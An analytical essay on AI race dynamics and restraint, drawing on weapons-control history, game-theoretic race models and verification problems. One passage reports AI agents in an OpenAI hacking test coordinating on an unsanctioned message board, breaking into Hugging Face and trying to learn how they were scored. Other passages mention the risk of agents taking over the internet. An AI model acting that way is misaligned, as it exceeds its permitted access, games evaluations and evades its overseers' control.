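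In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The feared epidemics never came, and governments relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up.

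The biologists competed for discoveries and prizes, but losing a Nobel Prize is much less serious than losing a war. The pause was short and did not affect most of their work. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and scientists who did one in secret could not publish the results without revealing what they had done. Many scientists depended on the same public funders, who could enforce the rules that followed. An accident would probably have harmed the researchers and their neighbours first, so they had a direct interest in preventing one.

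Armed rivals have few of these advantages. The Asilomar organisers kept germ warfare off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out the people most likely to misuse the technique. Soviet weapon scientists were soon using genetic engineering to make germs that resisted antibiotics.

In these four cases, what governments stood to lose by holding back is a better guide to whether they agreed to limits than how frightened they were. The bomber was feared most, but governments also valued it most and limited it least. Whether an agreement held depended more on whether others could detect or punish a breach.

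| | Strength of fear | Military value | Ease of checking | Was restraint agreed? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers, 1932–40 | Very strong, including among British ministers | High | Hard, because airliners could carry bombs | Only a wartime promise to spare civilians | No |
| Poison gas, 1925–45 | Strong | Moderate, and armies disliked it | Easy to notice large-scale use, hard to count stocks | Yes, on use | In Europe, apart from isolated incidents, but not in Ethiopia or China |
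| Germ weapons, from 1969 | Moderate | Low for a nuclear power | Very hard | Yes, a complete ban | The United States complied, the Soviet Union did not |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Moderate, mainly among biologists | Not considered at Asilomar | Fairly easy | Yes, by the researchers | Yes, until safety rules replaced it |

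## Who says that competition in AI leaves no room for caution, and why?

Many American politicians and executives now think that artificial intelligence (AI), like the bomber in the 1930s, is too valuable to hold back. They worry most about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. The full argument against caution has five premises:

- Rivals will build it whatever the United States does.
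- A lead in AI is decisive.
- Caution would cost the United States its lead.
- No agreement can bind the rivals, because nobody could check that they were keeping it.
- Losing the race would be worse than the extra danger that comes from hurrying.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the lead is many months long, the leader has room for a safety test that takes a few weeks. If an agreement can bind the rivals, they can all slow down together. The last premise matters most in the game described earlier, where keeping up with a racing rival makes sense only if falling behind would be worse for a side than the added danger.

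Some people conclude that the United States should not slow down at all. Others conclude that it can slow down as long as it never falls behind an authoritarian rival, which in practice means China.

### Do not slow down

President Trump put this view most briefly in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him alongside his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The slogan implies that a lead is decisive but includes no reason to believe it. If winning means gaining a decisive advantage, the slogan is true by definition, but it is unclear whether anyone can win in that sense.

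David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and still advises Trump, warned in June that too much regulation could make the United States lose its lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the free, downloadable model that everyone else builds on, and that a slowdown would threaten both. His point about downloadable models is the better one, because a company can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, so a requirement that owners be able to recall their models would prohibit downloadable ones. But he also says that China already leads in such models, citing three billion downloads of one Chinese model, Qwen, in six months. China gained that lead without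 an American slowdown, and popularity with developers is very different from military dominance.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang stated the last premise most plainly, as a warning. In a 2025 strategy paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, they wrote that a race could push officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

### Slow down, but stay ahead

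Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly for safety. He said a "healthy lead" would let it stop to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack before the United States had finished, and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead that way.

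Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to use up some of the lead now. In September 2026, he called on the industry to slow the growth of model capabilities, an approach then known as pacing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

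Amodei's plan has a limit, which Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the "China clause". Companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that if they slow down more, China will take the lead, which would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". The Chinese projects might lose control of their systems or, if they kept control, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

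In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Only one of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, is about competition. His other reasons are that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so he would probably oppose a long pause even if China agreed to one. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also rejects the fatalistic idea that building AI means rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

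How much room competition leaves for caution depends on the size of the US lead. Sacks puts it at six to nine months, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best Chinese downloadable model only about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

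Amodei now suggests a legal "speed limit", a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. One wait would fit within a lead of six to nine months, but three 90-day waits would use up all nine months if China did not slow down. A single wait could use up a three-month lead. This arithmetic is rough, because companies also have unreleased models, and Chinese companies that learn from American releases would probably slow down somewhat too. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

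*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer, which is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The main one is to restrict sales of AI chips. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The underlying belief, stated in the company's paper on AI leadership in 2028, is that democracies "must lead" (Anthropic). Tighter chip controls would allow a longer slowdown, but they could also make China less willing to agree to one.

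The table shows which premises each of these statements uses. A dash means that the quoted statement does not rely on the premise openly.

| | Rivals will build it anyway | A lead is decisive | Caution costs the lead | Rivals cannot be bound | Losing is worse than the added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | Implied | Yes | Implied | – | – |
| Sacks, June 2026 | Implied | Implied | Yes | – | – |
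| Leavy, September 2026 | Implied | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a big lead can pay for it | They can, from a position of strength | Yes, for fear of lasting dictatorship |
| Amodei, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only if the slowdown exceeds the lead | Checking is hard, but worth attempting | For a full stop, not for slowing down |

The people who oppose any slowdown therefore give no argument in these statements for the two hardest premises. Trump's slogan does not rule out signing a treaty with China.

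### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

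Amodei gives the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind. The damage was small, but he thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His other reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

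Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, also says the incident alarmed people in the industry. But around the same time, Anthropic reported that users had tried to get help with research that could lead to biological weapons, and Jacob Coxon, who had recently worked there, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, echoed him.

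In their July letter, AI company employees had already called for an international effort to make pacing possible. On 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay, the leaders of the other large American laboratories supported him. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use, had opposed slowing down on 10 September.

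These statements are good evidence that the executives changed what they said, but weaker evidence that they acted differently. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, which could be expensive for the company. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whether or not other companies did, and has begun doing so. Neither company stopped improving its models. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example on the way, and that the example is still inadequate.

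In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Martin gives the usual answer, that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Sacks's question is also hard to reconcile with his warning in June, because China would gain as much ground if every American company slowed down voluntarily as it would if a law forced them to.

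Martin also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone will. He thinks this explains why the companies ask for pacing rather than an indefinite pause. Pacing is supposed to change when people build superintelligence and how careful they are, and the belief leaves both open.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration evidently thought that competition left room for some precautions, as long as the companies chose them.

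VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), OpenAI's leaders said that laboratories should have to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies that helped write them.

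That suspicion is reasonable, and people who want much stricter rules share it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. But his conclusion is the opposite of Sacks's. He argues that somebody other than the companies should set the pace, because nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and an unregulated commercial race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A rule can help Anthropic and still make the race safer, so its critics need to show that it would help Anthropic without making the race safer.

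### What AI researchers expect

The executives speak for a small part of the field. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants who had published at leading conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, assuming that science continued without major disruption. That date was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the participants saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

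In the same survey, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%, or 10% when the question specified that humans had been unable to control the AI. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, about 35% of respondents chose slower, 38% chose faster, and the rest preferred the current rate. Fear of a terrible outcome was therefore common in 2023, but most respondents did not want slower progress.

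The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people in March 2025. About three-quarters of them thought that simply scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. About 70% opposed halting research towards it until there was a way to control it fully.

Both surveys are poor guides to current opinion because their participants answered before AI began doing much of the work of developing new AI systems. The employees' letter is more recent, but its signers were self-selected, so it cannot show what the typical researcher believes.

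### How a race can wear away safety

The standard model of an AI race appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which first circulated in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and everyone's payoff is 0.

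A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can let it win and expect (1 − e) × s. To overtake, it must cut its own safety below s − d, and its expected payoff would then be less than s − d. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

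s ≤ d / e.

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

In the model, a longer lead allows more safety, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue, but halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead corresponds to the case of complete enmity. If Chinese leaders even slightly preferred a safe American victory to a disaster, the United States could slow down somewhat more, because China would not find it worth taking every possible risk to overtake.

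Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that races became more dangerous when teams knew more about one another's skills. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later showed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that such knowledge can make a race either safer or more dangerous. A team can take fewer risks if it learns that its rival is far behind, but may take more if it learns that the race is close. This complicates verification, because inspectors who show that a rival is keeping an agreement may also reveal how close it is to winning.

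In the original model, teams cannot make an agreement or stay out of the race. The thresholds from Roussel and colleagues, mentioned earlier, apply to the choice to stay out.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they support the case against it. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

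If both are true, a race brings three dangers. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the leader finishes. A system powerful enough to defeat the world's armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and progress fast enough to give such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American victory could end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

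Spying is a further problem for the leader, because the United States gains no lasting lead if China can steal its work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superpowers are in a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Judging by their text, a side that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap these two payoffs, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so a state should hold back whenever q is above about 11%.

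That low figure depends on giving the lone racer a payoff of only 2. Someone who believes in a decisive advantage might value winning alone nearly as much as mutual restraint. If winning alone is worth 9, a state needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman reply that war, loss of control and dictatorship would destroy most of the value of winning, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that thought it had a 99% chance of keeping control could accept both of their assumptions and race without contradicting itself.

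Another of their examples shows when a state that fears losing control of superintelligence would still race to build it. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and believes that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. On these numbers, it should build. An agreement would change the answer only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. The example leaves out the other two dangers, war and dictatorship. If racing added more than ten percentage points of risk from these, the United States should hold back even without an agreement.

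The danger of war is real but uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves.

Events have weakened Katzke and Futerman's case for verification more than the rest of their argument. They thought that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors could check for one without exposing much else. But Amodei describes self-improvement as already starting across the industry, in the same companies that sell AI to the public. Inspectors would have to look inside those companies, which hold commercial and military secrets. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do this, and American companies have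 begun to admit them. Nobody has yet shown that China or the United States would admit evaluators the other country trusted.

The argument is therefore a strong reply to people who say that superintelligence will be both all-powerful and easy to control. It is weaker against someone who wants an ordinary economic lead. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue such a lead without building superintelligence, but if each better model earns more money, there is no obvious point at which a company should stop.

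### Is there one race to win?

The idea of a single AI race assumes that China is taking part. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Brookings notes that China's national programmes aim mainly to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The American government has not always acted as if it were in a decisive race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China.

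Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean to lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other had better robots or more AI in its factories. A lead matters if it lets one side do something to the other that it cannot counter, and a higher test score does not show that. Drones, for example, need factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as AI.

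These doubts weaken the premise that a lead is decisive more than they weaken the belief that rivals will build powerful AI anyway. Chinese companies are only months behind, whatever their government intends, and according to Brookings, China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for offence as well as defence.

American talk of a race could also help to start one. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of "agitating for an AI Cold War" while denying that he is doing so. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Bauschard adds that Chinese leaders could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it was too late, perhaps against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

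### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei proposes coordinating with China, with checks that both sides comply, while the United States keeps its export controls. The two governments have started to talk but have not agreed to slow anything down.

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would also hold regular talks. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and, like the hotline of 1963, it requires little of either side.

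Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that promise.

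## How far does the weapons history answer that argument?

Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so people who argue about whether competition leaves room for caution look for evidence in earlier races, above all the race for the bomb. They use it to support opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Others, including the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, want an AI counterpart to the agency that inspects nuclear plants (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

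*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy, though they accept that countries could race in military AI. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can help even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, examples of what failed, and a precedent for discussing radical plans. The precedent is the weakest of these as evidence, since governments once discussed giving uranium mines to a world authority but never did it.

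The nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years from 1958, which is enough to refute the general claim that competition never leaves room for caution. The pause is much weaker evidence about whether there is room for caution in AI, which depends on the five premises set out earlier.

### Will somebody build it whatever anyone does?

Many people at AI companies think superintelligence might destroy civilisation but keep working on it. To find out why, Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, looked through Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons people had for building the bomb. He found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers, and thinks it extremely likely that somebody will build superintelligence if it is feasible.

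He is right about the motives. Chadwick believed that some country would build the bomb anyway, and an AI company could reason the same way today. But people did build the bomb, so studying its makers cannot show how often people give up something they fear. Most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, and the United States gave up germ weapons.

These examples are less comforting if one builder is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten organisations could build superintelligence and each has an 80% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With five organisations, it is 33%. The spread of the bomb therefore supports the belief that somebody will build a feared weapon, though it also shows that most of those able to build one may hold back. But governments influenced one another's decisions through alliances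 and treaties, so the history does not support the claim that somebody will build it "whatever anyone does".

A country can also be wrong about whether its rival is racing. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued that the United States twice sprinted against an opponent that was not sprinting, first over the atomic bomb and then over long-range missiles. They say Germany decided against a sprint in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

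This is a good reason to check what a rival is doing before starting a crash programme, but a weaker reason to think that the AI race is imaginary. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, and the best are only months behind. Belief in the missile gap lasted as long as it did because nobody could see the Soviet missiles. Outsiders still cannot see the models that companies keep to themselves, or how much the Chinese government wants superintelligence. People can also underestimate a rival, as Groves did when he forecast the Soviet bomb.

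Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency". The project is an odd example, since Rotblat's departure changed nothing and the government rejected the Franck committee's main advice. AI researchers may be in a stronger position. Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) counts the elite engineers in the hundreds, and they can explain in public why they are leaving, which security officers forbade Rotblat to do. But their bargaining power may not last, since Anthropic's models were already writing 80% of its code by June, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026).

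### Private companies and civilian benefits

Governments owned the bomb from the start. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that the danger from AI is new in that it comes from private business, from the same commercial logic that produced search engines and targeted advertising. He thinks comparisons to Los Alamos make the present situation look tidier than it is.

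Gibbons accepts one part of the comparison, that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But she quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

Private ownership makes restraint easier in one respect, because American AI companies all answer to one government, whereas no authority could make both the United States and the Soviet Union stop. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, Congress can end it with a law that applies to all of them. The nuclear comparison therefore fits the rivalry with China much better than the rivalry among American companies. It is most misleading when one American company uses it to explain why it cannot slow down for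 fear of another.

Civilian benefits make restraint harder. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats this as the basic flaw in the comparison, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Ferguson points out that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors, and that the first bomb came six years before the first nuclear electricity. He offers this as a warning about which uses people develop first. It also means that most nuclear agreements take very little away from civilians, since warheads don't supply heat or power. A halt to AI development might delay medical treatments and would cost companies money.

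Aviation is the closer precedent, and it is discouraging. Governments in the 1930s could not agree to abolish bombers partly because they wanted to keep airliners, which could carry bombs. The biologists' pause of 1974 worked better because it covered only a few kinds of experiment and let the rest of biology continue. An AI agreement could similarly allow today's systems and forbid superintelligence, but this would require knowing in advance which training runs would produce it.

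### Is a lead decisive, and would caution lose it?

For four years the United States had the only atomic bombs in the world. Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make the Russians more manageable, but during those years Stalin blockaded Berlin and built a bomb of his own. The monopoly did not let the United States dictate to its rival, which is strong evidence against the slogan that whoever wins the race wins everything.

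There are two reasons not to apply this directly to AI. The United States chose not to attack while it alone had atomic bombs, and Ferguson doubts that its leaders would show as much restraint today. Also, an AI system, unlike an atomic bomb, may be able to design its successor, so a small lead in AI could grow by itself.

Ferguson compares China's position now to the Soviet Union's between 1945 and 1949. In April Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, and estimated that others would match it in six to eighteen months. Ferguson thinks China might act before the United States could use such an advantage, probably by taking control of the sea around Taiwan and of the island's chip factories. When the Soviet Union was behind, it sped up its own weapons program instead of attacking. But Stalin could not seize Los Alamos, and China has an option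 he lacked because Taiwan is close to its coast.

The missile gap and York's study of the hydrogen bomb both suggest that American leaders often overestimated how much they would lose by waiting. These cases weaken the claim that being cautious means losing the lead, but the history of spying is less encouraging. According to Hatz, Toby Ord argues from the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even with secrecy as strict as at Los Alamos. If he is right, a company that left its safety work until the end would have hardly any time for it.

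Copying also has an effect that favours the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two countries in an AI race, a follower advances partly by its own research and partly by copying. If it closes a share δ of the gap G each month by copying, and covers a distance a by its own work, it catches a leader that has stopped after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. If the follower copies nothing, a six-month lead lasts six months after the leader stops. If copying at first contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, the same lead lasts about twelve. Gan took the twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the amount of copying, so neither figure is a measurement. The point is still useful because the usual estimates of the American lead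 measure how far behind China is while both countries are advancing, and a follower that depends on copying would need longer than that to catch a leader that stopped.

In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts it to 29%. But a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk gets too high raises the chance of catastrophe to 97%, because the delay comes late and lets the follower catch up when both systems are at their most dangerous. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country finishes. If the follower's project continues regardless, the leader's pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%.

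### Can rivals bind themselves?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while planning for war with each other, so the claim that nothing can bind rivals is false. Ferguson wants the United States and China to sign similar treaties on AI, and to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading to other countries. He says the first Cold War produced no such agreements until the 1970s because the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He thinks China has a reason to talk sooner, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

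His dates are a little off, and the error matters because Khrushchev signed the test ban in 1963, when the Soviet Union was well behind. A weaker power will therefore sometimes agree to a limit. But Stalin was in an even weaker position in 1946, and he reacted by hurrying to catch up. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one side's advantage, as the Baruch plan seemed to. A pause that froze an American lead while the United States kept restricting China's chip supply would look much the same to Beijing.

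The people most afraid of superintelligence also think that governments can stop it. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they expect human extinction if it is built with anything like present methods. Their co-authors include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger and colleagues also write that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe, so their warning is conditional.

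Yudkowsky and Soares want far more than the nuclear powers agreed to. Most nuclear agreements came after the weapons existed, and limited them without stopping them. Tests continued underground after the 1963 agreement, and the number of warheads rose after the 1972 agreement. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. A similar limit on the number of superintelligences would not be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want none to be built.

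Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone had it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit when no country had stationed any there, and the ABM Treaty ruled out nationwide missile defences that neither side had finished. In both cases the superpowers doubted that the banned system was worth having. They never agreed in advance to give up a weapon that both thought decisive. The Fermi–Rabi proposal would have tested whether they could, but Truman's advisers did not pursue it.

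Campaigners who want to freeze AI development have taken the nuclear freeze movement as their model. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer had a point, because a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet SS-20s in place and given Reagan no missiles to trade for them. But the movement helped push Reagan towards the offer that became the INF Treaty. The AI campaigners may likewise influence policy without winning a freeze. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans wanted AI regulated, but the nuclear freeze was also popular and never became policy.

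### Is there enough time?

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development that every laboratory could verify. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the company's main doubt is whether there is enough time, since governments took decades to set up the inspections behind earlier treaties and to trust one another, and they will not have that long with AI. He adds that China is an obstacle Anthropic left out, because he expects it to support safeguards mainly to reduce the American lead.

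Decades is roughly how long it took to develop the satellites, the seismographs and the habit of negotiating, but the individual agreements came faster. The INF Treaty took six years from Reagan's offer to the signing, SALT I took under three, and the hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Even that pace may be slow for AI. Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks its models could reliably finish was doubling about every four months. At that rate, after two years of talks the models could finish tasks 64 times as long as when the talks began.

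This objection is strong against waiting for a complete inspection treaty but weak against simpler measures. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which rivals share more about what they are doing without agreeing to limits.

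### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the inspectors did this by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. No test of this kind can show that an AI system is harmless before anyone uses it. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

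Anthropic also says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The best answer is to count chips. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of them, few factories can make the best ones, and data centres use a lot of electricity. Several of the proposals in Hatz's review treat chips the way arms control treats uranium. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, so an inspector who has counted them still has to find out what they are being used for. The Acheson–Lilienthal report described a similar difficulty with atomic energy.

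### How growing computing power wears an agreement down

Suppose that two countries overcome all this and agree to pause. Gan shows that their agreement could still become harder to keep every month, even if neither cheats. Both countries stop improving their models, so the gap between the models stays the same, but they continue safety research and keep installing chips. If computing power doubles every six months, a country that starts cheating in the second year has far more of it than one that starts on the first day, so it catches up sooner. In Gan's main example, the leader has twelve months to respond if cheating starts at once, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

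The response time matters because inspectors need time to find the cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a continuing secret programme, and w the response time in months. The chance that cheating goes undetected for that long is e^(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

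1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. Catching about a third of cheats in time is enough to deter them.

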